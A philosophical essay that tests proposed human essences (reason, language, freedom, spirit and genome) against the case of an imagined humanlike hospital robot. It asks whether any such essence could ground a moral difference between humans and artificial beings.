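# Human essence as a criterion for being human, and whether it separates humans morally from artificial beings

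## What an essence is, and what a human essence would have to do

A human essence is whatever makes a human being human, as opposed to the features that humans merely happen to have. Philosophers have argued about what it is since Plato and Aristotle. Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer point out in *Recent Work on Human Nature* (2014) that the idea of human nature developed through contrasts with animals on one side and with machines or gods on the other. The contrast with machines is at issue when people hold that humans matter morally in a way that machines do not because humans have an essence that no machine shares.

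Suppose a company builds a robot that nobody can tell from a human being. It works in a hospital for ten years, jokes with the night staff, complains about its knees, and grieves, or seems to, when a patient dies. When a technician opens a panel in its back, a nurse looks inside and says that it was a good colleague but lacks the human essence.

She may be claiming only that the robot came from a factory and has circuits where she has nerves, which nobody would dispute. She may mean that nothing goes on inside it, and that there was never any pain behind its complaints. Or she may mean that it does not count, whatever goes on inside it, because it is not one of us. The word "essence" covers all three claims, though different evidence bears on each. The essence she has in mind cannot consist in how a being looks, talks or behaves, because ten years in the robot's company did not reveal that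 it was missing.

### Saying what a thing is

The oldest method for stating an essence is definition by genus and difference. Aristotle set it out in his logical works. The definition places a thing in a wider class, the genus, and then names the difference that separates it from everything else in that class. A square, for example, is a rectangle whose sides are equal. Plato had already tried a rough version on human beings in his *Statesman*, where a speaker arrives at "featherless biped". The phrase picks out roughly the right creatures, though taken literally it also includes the hospital robot, and it doesn't explain what a human being is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence*, later Aristotelians called a definition nominal if it only identifies the members of a kind, as Plato's roughly does, and real if it captures the essence. Their standard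 example of a real definition was "rational animal".

Aristotle did not think that one difference was enough to define a kind of animal. Neil Roughley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, describes the long list of human marks in Aristotle's zoology: speech, hands, upright posture, blinking, hair on both eyelids, fleshy buttocks, and the largest and moistest brain. Most scholars now agree that Aristotle never meant to set conditions that an organism must meet to belong to the species. That aim seems to have come from his Neoplatonic and Catholic interpreters, so classical philosophy offers less support for a one-line human essence than its reputation suggests.

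In the second half of the twentieth century philosophers mostly took another route and explained essence through necessity. On this modal account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* sets out in detail, an essential property is one that a thing could not have lacked, and an accidental property is one that it has but might have lacked. The usual formula includes a clause about existence:

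F is essential to x if and only if x has F and, necessarily, if x exists, then x has F.

Without that clause, a dog called Emma would be a dog only by accident, because she might never have existed. The account also distinguishes properties a thing could not have lacked from properties it cannot lose. A man who once served as an Athenian soldier can never lose the property of having served, but the property is accidental because he might never have served.

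Kit Fine's *Essence and Modality* (1992, published in print in 1994) argued that necessity is too coarse to define essence. In his best-known example, he considers the set whose only member is Socrates. On the standard view of sets, if Socrates exists then the set must exist and he must belong to it. The modal account therefore makes belonging to the set part of his essence, yet explaining what Socrates is does not require mentioning sets. It is in the nature of the set to have Socrates as its member, but it is not in his nature to belong to the set, and facts about necessity do not capture this difference. The modal account also makes it essential to Socrates that he is distinct from the Eiffel Tower and that there are infinitely many prime numbers, since he could not exist without both being true. Fine accepts that whatever is essential to a thing is also necessary to it, but he denies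 the converse. He returns to the older idea that an essence is what a definition of the thing itself would state.

Sam Cowling and Nathan Wildman try to repair the modal account by admitting only "sparse" properties into a thing's nature, roughly those that play a causal role and ground real resemblances. Koslicki, in *Modality and Essence in Contemporary Metaphysics*, doubts that this works. If the sparse properties are those of fundamental physics, then Socrates has no nature at all, and even being human is not essential to him. If they come from all the sciences, sets are probably excluded, and the account can't explain why membership is essential to the set containing Socrates but not to Socrates himself.

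Timothy Williamson, in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions*, challenges the example of Socrates and his set. It seems essential to the number 8 that it is 7 + 1, since one reaches 8 by adding 1 to 7, but not that it is 9 − 1. But 7 + 1 and 9 − 1 are the same number, so the two claims must be true or false together. Williamson argues that people reject answers to the question "What is it?" that sound irrelevant, including some correct ones, and that the verdict about Socrates and his set comes from the same habit. Fine has replied that people may misread "9 − 1" as a description, a mistake that would not affect the Socrates case. In an *Afterword* to the exchange, Williamson finds this psychologically implausible, because descriptions are much clumsier to think with than arithmetical notation.

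The dispute is more relevant to the hospital robot than its set theory suggests. Every human being has the property of being distinct from this particular robot, and could not exist without it. The modal account therefore gives all humans an essential property that the robot lacks, but that property doesn't help the nurse. If Fine is right, it was never part of any human's essence, while if Williamson is right, essences contain many irrelevant properties and she still has to say which ones matter.

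She also has to say whether she is talking about humankind or about particular humans. Every bachelor must be unmarried, but Michael, who is a bachelor, could have married. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on essential properties explains that even if all cats must be animals, it doesn't follow that this particular cat had to be one. If reason were the essence of humankind, nothing without reason would be human. A woman who lost all her reason to dementia would then stop being human, but she might still exist. It would follow that she had stopped existing only if we added that each human being is essentially human. Few people will accept either conclusion about a relative with dementia, which gives grounds for doubting that reason is the essence of humankind. A property can also be essential to a particular human without being essential to humankind. On one popular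 view, coming from a particular egg and sperm is essential to each person, but humans do not all come from the same ones.

### Locke's two essences

John Locke denied that anything is essential to an individual apart from the sort in which people place it. In *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he wrote that "there is nothing I have is essential to me". A fever might take away his reason or memory, an accident might alter his shape, and other creatures might have reason in a very different body. Reason is essential to him only when someone counts him as a man, and only if the idea that the word "man" stands for includes reason.

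Locke calls this idea the nominal essence. For gold, it is the idea of a yellow body of a certain weight that melts and can be hammered into shape. The real essence of gold is its inner constitution, the arrangement of tiny parts on which its colour, weight and other properties depend. Locke suggests that the nominal essence of man is voluntary motion, sense and reason, joined to a body of a certain shape. He says that God knows the real essence of man, and that the angels possibly do too. He compares human ignorance of it to that of a countryman looking at the great clock at Strasburg, who sees the hand move and hears the hour strike but knows nothing of the springs and wheels.

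The medieval Aristotelians held that a thing's "substantial form" both placed it in its species and caused its typical properties. Locke split these roles between the real essence, which causes the properties, and the nominal essence, which sorts things into species. On his view, nature makes things alike, but people choose which similarities count for membership, a point that Nauta (2025) also stresses in his reading of Locke. Locke argued partly from unusual human births. If nature cast all humans in one mould, he thought, no infant would fit it badly, yet some plainly do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Locke gives the Aristotelian answer that the form was the same but the matter was not suited to receive it. Locke's argument therefore doesn't refute the Aristotelian view, though defenders of that view still need some evidence for the mould.

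By the nominal essence Locke describes, the robot is human if it really has sense and reason, and as far as anyone could observe, it does. People could add "born of human parents" to their idea of a human being to exclude the robot, but that would be a decision about a word and would not show that the robot lacks anything that ought to matter to the nurse. The robot certainly differs from her in its real essence, its hidden constitution, but Locke held that nobody sorts things by real essences because nobody knows them. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam later argued that hidden structure does determine what counts as gold or water. Whether it could also determine what counts as human is a question for biology.

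### The jobs of a human essence

Locke's division leaves out a third role, which is to set a standard. Roughley's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes several things people have wanted human nature to do, and three matter here. Human nature should sort beings into human and non-human. It should explain why humans typically turn out as they do, as something in the acorn explains the oak. And it should set the standard, a mature form that human beings ought to reach or that others ought to help them reach. Aristotle could combine the explanation and the standard because he thought that living things grow towards an end that is also what is good for them. Anyone who doesn't share that belief has to defend each role separately.

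Twentieth-century critics of essentialism were mostly concerned with whether an essence could sort humans from non-humans and explain what humans are like. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, whom Kronfeldner and colleagues quote, described the essentialist as someone who believes in "some characteristic unique to and shared by all members of Homo sapiens" that explains why they are as they are. A property may do one of these jobs but not the other. Language explains a great deal about human life, perhaps including morality, but some humans never acquire it, so it cannot be the criterion for being human. Critics of using an essence to set a standard for humans complain that it brands people who fall short as deficient or less than human.

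Roughley also records a much less demanding use of "nature", found in Plato and Aristotle, in which the natural is whatever no agent produced on purpose. A robot has no nature in this sense, which may be part of what people understand when someone says that it has no essence. This contrast does not by itself support a moral conclusion. If a god made the world on purpose, as Plato held, then humans were also produced on purpose, and believers do not usually infer that humans matter less.

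### Organisms, persons and moral status

The word "human" is also ambiguous. In one sense, a human is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*, which split from its nearest relatives an estimated 150,000 years ago. But some writers on human nature also include older species of the genus *Homo*, and others seem to mean only behaviourally modern people, with their symbols and complex tools, whose way of life many researchers think was fully developed by about 50,000 years ago.

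In another sense, "human" means "person", a being with the capacities thought to earn the fullest respect, such as reason and self-awareness, whatever its species. Thomas Aquinas counted humans, angels and God as persons. Immanuel Kant preferred to write of "rational beings" and treated humanity as one way among others of being rational. Roughley observes that, on this view, belonging to the human species is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person. Something that is not a biological organism could belong to the rational kind, and some members of the human species may not.

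The nurse's remark could mean two things. She may mean that the robot lacks what makes something a human organism. She is very likely right about that, but nothing about its treatment follows from it yet. Or she may mean that the robot lacks what makes something a person, which may matter a good deal for how it should be treated, but the circuits behind the panel do not prove it. It is easy to make the mistake of treating good evidence that the robot is not a human organism as proof that it is not a person.

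A being has moral status when others owe it moral consideration for its own sake. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, even if it has no owner, whereas someone who smashes a parked car wrongs the owner, not the car. Neither the two senses of "human" nor the three jobs directly determine which beings have moral status. Status may come in degrees, so the claim that robots do not matter as humans do can mean that they have less of it or none. Inferring either conclusion from the claim that robots lack the human essence requires a premise connecting that essence with what others owe to those who have it.

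### Four tests for a proposed essence

A proposed essence must meet several conditions at once to justify treating all humans in a way that machines have no claim to. The following checklist is original to this report.

- Coverage: every human being has the proposed essence, including infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities.
- Exclusion: artificial beings lack it, either as they now are or in principle.
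- Content: one can say what it is without using the word "human" again.
- Relevance: having it is a reason to treat a being better.

Coverage and exclusion resemble the two halves of Sober's formula, "shared by all" and "unique to". Exclusion is a weaker requirement than uniqueness, however, because it concerns only artificial beings, so a property that humans share with dogs could pass. The test of content is needed because phrases like "the human spirit" may well refer to something without specifying what. A property can pass these three tests and still fail the test of relevance. For example, all humans have the property of being distinct from the hospital robot, the robot lacks it, and its content is clear, but it gives nobody a reason to do anything. A proposal also has to use "human" in one sense throughout. Finding one property that covers all human organisms and another that makes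 persons worthy of respect does not establish a single essence that does both.

Weak exclusion is the claim that the artificial beings that exist today lack the property, and strong exclusion is the claim that no artificial being could ever have it. Facts about what present systems can do and how engineers build them may support the weak claim, but a new system may overturn it. The strong claim needs an argument that connects the property to something design could not supply, perhaps descent from human parents or an immaterial soul. The weak claim does not help the nurse, because her robot is imaginary and has, by stipulation, every ability that anyone could observe. She has to show that it lacks the essence despite these abilities, and if she thinks no improved model would have it either, she is committed to the strong claim.

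People who believe in a human essence can say more or less about what it is. A strict definition would state conditions that all humans and nothing else meet. A list of typical traits, such as Aristotle's eyelids and upright posture, is less demanding. It has plenty of content, but it describes most humans and fails to cover all of them. The least demanding option is to use "human essence" as a name for something still to be discovered. Locke thought all talk of the real essences of natural things was like this, because people suppose that such essences exist without knowing what they are.

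A name of that kind can be legitimate. People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone had heard of atomic number 79. They could tell gold from its imitations because the imitations eventually behaved differently in fire or acid. That method does not work for the robot, which by hypothesis never behaves differently. The open panel shows that its insides differ from the nurse's, but whether that difference is the relevant one depends on what the human essence is. Until she can say something about that essence, she does not know that the robot lacks it.

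## Reason, language and freedom as the human essence

The nurse could answer that the human essence is a capacity that humans have and machines lack. Reason and speech are the traditional candidates, and either would serve her better than the hairy eyelids and upright posture in Aristotle's zoology. One can define reasoning without using the word "human". It also seems relevant to how others should treat a being, because a being that reasons can follow an argument about its own treatment and object to the conclusion. A single capacity might also explain much else about human life, since law, money, science and jokes all depend on language.

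### Aristotle's rational animal

In *Politics*, Aristotle distinguishes humans from other animals by their speech. He says that many animals use their voices to show pleasure and pain, but only humans can tell one another what is useful or harmful, and therefore what is just or unjust. Households and states exist because their members share a sense of these things, so political life depends on speech. He also holds that "things are defined by their working and power". A stone hand is therefore a hand in name only, because it can't do what hands do.

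That principle is a good reason to define humans by what they can do, but it doesn't obviously favour the nurse. Unlike the stone hand, her robot did a colleague's work for ten years. If working and power determine what counts as human, the robot has a better claim to the name than some of the patients it looked after.

Aristotle's claims about reason are more complicated than the slogan "rational animal", which, as Roughley notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not occur in the passage of the *Politics* that people cite for it. Aristotle thought that other animals also have some practical intelligence, though less than humans, and that only humans can deliberate or think in the way mathematics and philosophy require. Yet he also says that slaves have no deliberative faculty at all. A natural slave shares in reason "enough to apprehend, but not to have" it, which seems to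 mean that he can follow reasons that someone else supplies. In his view, women have the deliberative faculty but it lacks authority, and in children it is immature. In the chapter where he denies slaves deliberation, Aristotle also calls it absurd to deny them all virtue, since "they are men and share in rational principle".

Aristotle was wrong that slaves lack the capacity to deliberate, and his mistake served their owners. But newborn babies do lack it, so his definition of humans as rational animals still has a problem. Defining humans by a demanding kind of reason, such as deliberation, excludes some humans along with other animals, while defining them by practical intelligence includes more humans but also other animals. Roughley concludes that Aristotle recognised no capacity for reason that all humans and only humans have. He adds that Aristotle described contemplation, the highest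 kind of reason, as a share in the divine and thought that natural science could not study it, so "rational animal" may never have been a biological claim.

Aristotle writes that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, as the statues of Daedalus were said to move by themselves. He regards a slave as a kind of living instrument, so a slave and an automatic loom would do the same work in the household, yet he counts only the slave as human. He therefore can't be basing the difference on the work, or on the power to deliberate, which he thinks slaves lack.

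### Language, symbols and social relations

Aristotle's difficulty arises partly from treating reason as an extra faculty added to the ones humans share with animals. Johann Gottfried Herder, a German philosopher, rejected that view in his *Treatise on the Origin of Language* (1772). Herder thought that the narrower an animal's sphere of life is, the surer its instincts are, as with a spider that weaves without being taught. Humans, in his view, have weak instincts and no fixed sphere, but they have *Besonnenheit*, or reflective awareness, which gives all their other powers a different direction.

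Herder's example is a sheep. A hungry wolf sees it as prey and a ram sees it as a mate, but a human being who wants nothing from it can attend to it and pick out its bleating as the mark by which to know it again. When the sheep returns and bleats, the person recognises it as the one that bleats. Herder held that this inner mark is already a word, even if nobody ever speaks it aloud. On this view, being able to name things changes human sight, hunger and fear themselves, so language is not just a tool added to an otherwise complete human being.

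This account explains more than a list of separate talents could, and it gives language a plausible moral importance, since language affects everything that happens to a person. It also makes it harder for the criterion to cover every human being, because if reflective awareness directs all human powers, a human being without it is hard even to describe. Herder accepted that this awareness must be present from a child's first thought, before the child can speak. He is therefore committed to the idea that a being can have a capacity by nature even while that capacity is undeveloped, and later defenders of a rational nature rely on this idea.

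Ernst Cassirer, in *An Essay on Man* (1944), proposed defining humans as symbolic animals rather than rational ones, because myth, religion and poetry are as distinctive of humans as science is, and "reason" describes them badly. He distinguished symbols from signals. A dog that salivates at a bell is responding to a signal, because it associates the bell with food. A symbol can stand for something absent or nonexistent, and anyone who grasps one symbol can grasp that anything may have one. His main evidence was Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy. She had learned to make finger signs without understanding that they were names. Then her teacher held one of her hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller realised that everything had a name and spent the rest of the day asking for more names.

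The case shows that symbolic thought doesn't depend on hearing, sight or speech, so the definition can cover people who lack them. It doesn't show that the definition covers people whose disabilities prevent them from using any symbols. Cassirer also insisted that his definition was functional, meaning that it concerns what humans do, such as making languages and religions, and makes no claim about an underlying substance. Anyone who accepts such a definition can't consistently exclude a machine because of what it is made of. If the robot really uses symbols, it fits the definition of a symbolic animal except that it isn't an animal.

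Karl Marx objected to looking for the human essence inside the individual. Ludwig Feuerbach had argued in *The Essence of Christianity* (1841) that the idea of God is an inverted picture of the human essence. Marx replied in the sixth of his theses on Feuerbach, notes he wrote in 1845, that this essence "is no abstraction inherent in each single individual" and that in reality it is "the ensemble of social relations". *From Philosophical Anthropology to Social Ontology and Back* finds a paradox in the thesis because it combines opposed definitions of "human essence". One can read Marx as saying either that social relations form each person's essence, or that no individual has an essence and the phrase properly refers to a structure in which individuals take part. On either reading, the essence of people in a feudal village differs from that of people in a factory town.

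A criterion based on social relations covers humans well, since a newborn is already somebody's daughter and a man in a coma is still a husband. But the robot had social relations too, since it had a supervisor and joked with the night staff. A follower of Marx might reply that a machine belongs to the relations of production only as equipment through which people relate to one another. However, Aristotle also classed the slave as equipment of the household. A society's existing relations reflect how its members already treat one another, so the nurse can't use them to judge whether the hospital was right to treat her colleague as it did.

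### Descartes' two tests

René Descartes treated reason as something inside the individual and asked how others could detect it. In part V of his *Discourse on Method* (1637), he imagined machines that looked like humans and imitated human actions as closely as possible, and he offered two ways to tell them from real humans.

*Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* distinguishes a rough version of Descartes's speech test from a more careful one. In the rough version, a machine could never put words together to declare its thoughts. In the more careful version, Descartes concedes that a machine might produce words, and even fitting ones. It might ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out in pain when touched in another. But it could not arrange words in ever new ways to respond to the meaning of whatever people say to it, which he thought even the dullest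 human being could do.

The other test concerns action in general. A machine might do many things as well as a human or better, but it would fail at others, and the failures would show that it didn't act from knowledge. Descartes calls reason a universal instrument that serves in every kind of situation, whereas a mechanism needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He concludes that it is "morally" impossible for a machine to contain enough different arrangements to cope with all the events of life as humans do through reason. "Morally" impossible then meant impossible for practical purposes, so his conclusion rests on something like an engineering estimate, which could turn out to be wrong.

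Language has held up badly as a criterion for separating humans from machines. Descartes' careful version of the language test requires apt replies to whatever anyone says. Machines now pass it, because language models reply to the sense of sentences that nobody has written before, on nearly any subject.

Descartes' test of action is harder to judge. His premise that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action looks false, because one trained network can translate a contract, correct a proof and write a program. But these tasks are all done at a computer, and Descartes was thinking of the whole of life, most of which requires a body.

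He also expected a machine to fail in situations its maker had not prepared it for. A language model learns from so much human writing that many requests resemble something in it, so a good answer to one of them doesn't show how well the model would handle something new. Original research, in mathematics or elsewhere, is a better test. Success there would be hard to attribute to preparation, because nobody has written down the answer, and a researcher also has to choose the question and recognise a worthless result.

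Passing Descartes' tests would not prove that a machine has reason. Descartes used flexible speech and action as signs of reason because he believed that no mechanism could produce them. If a mechanism does produce them, then either it has reason or they were never reliable signs. Both conclusions are a problem for someone who thinks reason is the human essence. The first means that a machine shares that essence, and the second undermines Descartes' evidence that other people have reason. She could still infer that other people have reason because their bodies resemble hers, but then she would be relying on biological resemblance to identify who is human, when she wanted to rely on reason.

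### A rational parrot and a list of traits

Locke argued that a being that plainly has reason may still not be human. He made the point with a story in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay* in 1694. Prince Maurice, who governed the Dutch colony in Brazil, heard of an old parrot there that could hold a conversation, and sent for it. The parrot remarked on the company of white men, then told the prince where it came from, that it belonged to a Portuguese man, and that its job was to look after the chickens. When he laughed, it assured him that it knew how to do this very well. The prince did not speak the bird's language, so he relied on two interpreters, whom he questioned separately and who gave the same account.

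If the prince's account was accurate, the parrot passed Descartes' language test. Locke asks whether a whole race of such parrots would count as men, and he expects everyone to answer that they would be rational animals but still parrots. Similarly, he expects people to call a creature of human shape with no more reason than a cat "a dull irrational man". He thinks that even someone who was sure the soul of the Roman emperor Heliogabalus was in one of their own hogs would not call the hog a man.

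Locke surveyed nobody, and in the chapter on the names of substances he had included reason in the ordinary idea of man. But his example doesn't need everyone to agree. If "human" simply meant "rational animal", it would be a contradiction to call the parrot rational and deny that it was human, and it isn't. A defender of the definition might reply that words can mislead people about essences, as they did for gold before anyone knew about atomic numbers. But gold's atomic number was hidden, whereas the story describes the parrot's reason openly, and still no one is tempted to call the bird a man.

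Such a bird might be what Locke calls a person, "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. The hospital robot may well be a person in this sense, though it is not a man, which Locke defines as an animal of a certain form. So someone who makes reason the human essence still needs an argument that only humans can be persons.

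Perhaps the mistake was to rely on one capacity. Many ordinary kinds have no single defining feature, and their members need only have enough of the traits on a list. In the following example, which uses an invented list and invented beings, a being counts as human if it has any three of five traits. The AI system gets a point for a trait if the same performance would earn a human one, but it gets no point for feeling, since nobody has shown that such systems feel anything.

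| Trait | Healthy adult | Newborn | Person in a deep coma | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses language | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves unfamiliar problems | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes long-term plans | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feels pleasure and pain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a living body | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With a threshold of three, the AI system counts as human and the newborn does not. A threshold of two includes the newborn and the AI system but leaves out the person in a coma. A threshold of one includes everybody, while four or five excludes the AI system but also the newborn and the person in a coma. No threshold can include every human and exclude the AI system, because it would have to be no higher than 1, the lowest human score, and also higher than 3, the AI system's score.

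A sceptic might say that the AI system only appears to plan and solve problems, which would cut its total to one, the same as that of the person in a coma. If the sceptic also denies that it uses language, its total falls to zero, and a threshold of one then includes the person and excludes the AI system. But the person reaches that threshold only by having a living body. Since he has no other trait on the list, any rule that counts him as human, even one that weights the traits, must treat a living body as sufficient by itself. Such a rule makes the other four traits unnecessary and counts an oak tree as human.

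Replacing "a living body" with "a living human body" would exclude the oak, but it would define humans by their biology, and the capacities would play no part. One could also give points for capacities that illness blocks or that a child has yet to develop, but this requires a different theory of what it is to have a capacity, and the list gives no support for that theory. Longer lists have the same problem if some human being has fewer of the listed traits than some machine.

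### Beings without a fixed essence

Freedom differs from the other capacities because it may explain why every list fails. In his *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), the Italian philosopher Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling the first man that other creatures have natures with set limits, but that man is to choose his own limits as "the maker and molder of thyself". For Pico, man's dignity lies in choosing whether to sink to the level of the beasts or rise to that of divine beings. This view still retains a kind of essence. If God gave all humans, and nothing else on earth, the power to choose a nature, then that power is what makes them human.

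Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, keeps the idea of self-making but removes God from it. He gives the example of a paper-knife, which an artisan makes from a conception of what it is and what it is for. Its essence, by which Sartre means the formulas and qualities that make it possible to produce and define it, therefore comes before its existence. People who believe in a creator usually picture God as an artisan who conceived of man in the same way. Sartre complains that the atheists of the eighteenth century rejected God but kept the idea of a human nature that every individual shares. If nobody conceived of humans in advance, he argues, then a human being first exists and only afterwards becomes something definite, through what he does.

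Sartre's view draws a line between humans and artefacts that no improvement in performance could erase. The hospital robot would fall on the same side as the paper-knife, because a company conceived it, built it and gave it a job. Sartre also offers some support for the line's relevance, since he thinks his view gives humans greater dignity than stones or tables and makes them responsible for what they are.

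Sartre's account of manufacture fits a paper-knife better than it fits a present AI system. The engineers who make a language model choose the structure of the network, the text it learns from and a measure of success. A training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well on that measure. Nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows, and its makers have to test it to find out what it can do. Unlike the maker of a paper-knife, the engineers know how to produce the system without being able to define in advance what they will get. They do have a purpose for it, and some developers also write a description of the character they want it to have, so to that extent an idea of the system still comes before the system itself.

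Lacking a blueprint does not make a trained system free. No artisan designed moss either, and Sartre contrasts human beings with moss. Having a maker also does not rule out freedom. Sartre counts Gabriel Marcel, a Catholic who believed in a creator, among the thinkers who hold that existence comes before essence. Parents sometimes have a child because they want someone to take over the farm, and the child can refuse. On Sartre's account, a human being differs from moss because it "propels itself towards a future and is aware that it is doing so". The paper-knife fails that condition because it has no awareness, whatever the artisan had in mind. Whether a trained system meets it depends on whether the system is aware of anything, and the history of its manufacture doesn't settle that.

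Freedom as a criterion also excludes some humans. A newborn has chosen nothing, and Sartre says that man at the start "will not be anything until later". He means that what man will become is still open. But if what matters about human beings is that they make themselves, then someone whose disability prevents him from ever forming a project is excluded, just as a person in a coma is excluded by the list of traits.

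### From intelligence to spirit

When machines acquire a capacity that was supposed to be the human essence, a believer in the essence can say that people had misidentified it. Rüdiger Safranski, a German philosopher, does this in his 2026 book *Die vierte Kränkung*. *Kränkung* means something between a blow and a humiliation. Freud wrote in 1917 that science had dealt human vanity three of them. Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin traced humans to the same ancestors as apes, and Freud himself found that the ego is not in charge of the mind. Safranski adds a fourth, that machines will surpass humans in intelligence. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, he responds that people were wrong to think intelligence made them special, and that what distinguishes them is *Geist*, or spirit. In his view, AI is intelligent but has no inner world in which to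 suffer, hope or fear. He calls humans "living spirit" and AI "dead spirit".

He illustrates the danger with E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* (1816), in which Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia and goes mad when she turns out to be an automaton. Safranski fears that people will make the same mistake with AI by crediting it with feelings when it only recognises human patterns and plays them back.

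Moving the human essence from intelligence to spirit can be criticized as a retreat, since intelligence was treated as the essence only until machines threatened to surpass humans in it. If machines came to show signs of spirit, one might expect the essence to be redefined again. But such a change can also be a correction. It looks more like one if there were grounds for the new view before the old one was challenged, and if something could still count against the new view.

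Safranski can meet the first of these conditions. Max Scheler, another German philosopher, had already replaced intelligence with spirit as the human essence in *The Human Place in the Cosmos* (1928), after experiments in which chimpanzees solved practical problems. Scheler wrote that a clever chimpanzee and Thomas Edison, considered purely as a technician, differed only in degree. A critic could call that an earlier stage of the same retreat, this time from apes. But Safranski also has a reason that doesn't depend on apes or machines. Hardly anyone thinks a brilliant person is more human than a slow one, which would be hard to explain if intelligence were the human essence.

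Safranski does less well on the other condition. If every display of feeling by a machine counts as pattern and playback, then nothing a machine does could be evidence that it has spirit. Descartes took a greater risk by naming things that a machine would never do. Safranski's claim could still be true, since a being may lack an inner life without showing it, but he needs other support for it. The columnist in Mint objects that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious, when scientists are only beginning to understand what consciousness is. The columnist doesn't think this ruins the book and sees its main contribution as reassurance in an anxious time, but reassurance gives the nurse no reason to believe that her colleague had no inner life.

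Spirit also has to be defined, or it is only a word for whatever machines lack. *The Fourth Offence*, Ute Körner Literary Agent's short description of the book, lists four things that humans have and algorithms lack: consciousness, emotions, the ability to reflect on their own behaviour, and free decision. Some of these matter morally more clearly than intelligence does, because a being that can suffer has a stake in how others treat it. But a newborn can't reflect on its own behaviour, and a person in a deep coma shows none of the four. The word "living" in Safranski's phrase might include both of them. If it means "conscious", it still leaves out the person in a coma. If it means "biologically alive", then biology, not spirit, separates that person from the machine.

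## Biology as the human essence

The person in the coma is a living human organism and the nurse's machine colleague is not, which may be all she meant. When the panel came off, she saw circuits where she expected tissue. She probably couldn't say which feature of the tissue makes someone human, but she could reply that biologists know, or will find out, and that her colleague didn't have it, whatever it is.

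### Gold, water and hidden structure

A well-known theory of how words refer supports that reply. In lectures he gave in 1970 and later published as *Naming and Necessity*, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people apply the word "gold" to some samples, and from then on it refers to whatever has the same inner nature as those samples, even if nobody knows what that nature is. The word therefore does not mean "yellow metal that melts and can be hammered into shape". If an illusion had made a blue metal look yellow all along, people would have to admit that gold is blue, but not that gold doesn't exist. And a metal that looked and behaved just like gold would not be gold if its atoms had a different number of protons.

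Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view in 1975. He imagined a planet whose lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He held that this liquid is not water, and was not water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the two apart.

Locke thought people cannot sort things by real essences because they do not know them. If Kripke and Putnam are right, people can, because they can mean "the same stuff as this" without knowing what the stuff is. Not knowing an essence therefore doesn't prove that there isn't one, and "human" might refer to whatever inner structure the nurse shares with her patients. According to Roughley's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke likewise assumed that tigers have an "internal structure" that explains why they typically grow into striped, meat-eating quadrupeds.

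This theory allows for a hidden human essence, but it doesn't show that there is one. Pointing at samples picks out an inner structure only if the samples share one, and sometimes they don't. In the nineteenth century, for example, chemists found that the stones people called jade were two different minerals. A theory of words can't settle whether human beings share an inner structure, as samples of gold do, because that depends on facts about human beings.

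Devitt (2018), in *Individual Essentialism in Biology*, separates two of Kripke's claims. The first is that a species has an essence that is at least partly inside its members and probably mostly genetic. The second is that an organism belongs to its species essentially, so this tiger could not have been anything but a tiger. The nurse needs only the first claim, so she can leave open whether she herself could have been something else. Biologists and philosophers of biology have criticised the first claim for decades.

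### Why a genome is not like an atomic number

Having 79 protons distinguishes gold from everything else and helps explain why gold is yellow. The genome is the obvious candidate for a feature that would likewise distinguish humans and help explain their traits, since it lies inside the organism, strongly affects its development, and is absent from robots. But it is hard to find anything in the genome that is both universal among humans and unique to them, as Sober's 1980 formula requires of an essence.

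No complete genome is common to all humans, because apart from identical twins everyone has a noticeably different one. A genetic essence would therefore have to be some part or feature of the genome. It can't be the number of chromosomes, since most people have 46 but people with Down's syndrome usually have 47. It can't be an individual gene either. Kronfeldner and colleagues cite the philosopher Samir Okasha for the point that no gene is both shared by every member of a species and absent from everything else.

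Different networks of genes can produce the same trait in different people, although many people assume that a shared trait must come from the same gene. The same network can also have different results in different circumstances. Biological features unique to humans are as hard to find as features all humans share. Humans and chimpanzees inherited a great many of the same genes from a single species that lived more than six million years ago, and unrelated species can evolve similar features independently.

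Suppose a survey found a stretch of DNA that every living human has and no other organism has. A child born the next day might have a mutation in that stretch. Nobody would conclude the child was not human, so the stretch was never necessary for being human, even while everyone had it. The philosopher of biology David Hull made this point in 1986. He allowed that a species may for a time have traits that are both universal and unique to it, but he called this "temporary, contingent and relatively rare". Mutation and the reshuffling of genes in each generation keep producing variation, and without variation a species could not evolve.

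An essentialist might answer that the variation is superficial, because every human being tends towards the same natural state and poor diet, illness or accident push people away from it in different directions. Sober traced this view to Aristotle and argued that it has no place in evolutionary biology. A geneticist can find out how tall a plant with certain genes will grow in rich soil, poor soil, sun and shade, but nothing in the genes marks one of those heights as the natural one. Biologists also don't need a hidden type behind the differences between organisms, because natural selection works on the differences themselves.

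Another way to defend the genome as the human essence is to say that no single gene is necessary, but a human must have enough of the genes on some long list. Hull also argued against this. One school of taxonomists had tried for years to sort organisms into species by overall similarity alone, and he took their results to show that there are indefinitely many ways to draw the boundaries if one looks only at which traits occur together. The list of five traits had a similar problem, since the choice of threshold decided who was human.

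A human genome is not sufficient for being human either. A hair root on the nurse's sleeve contains her whole genome but is not a human being. A definition can easily exclude the hair root by requiring a whole organism with the right sort of genome, but nobody has been able to specify what the right sort is.

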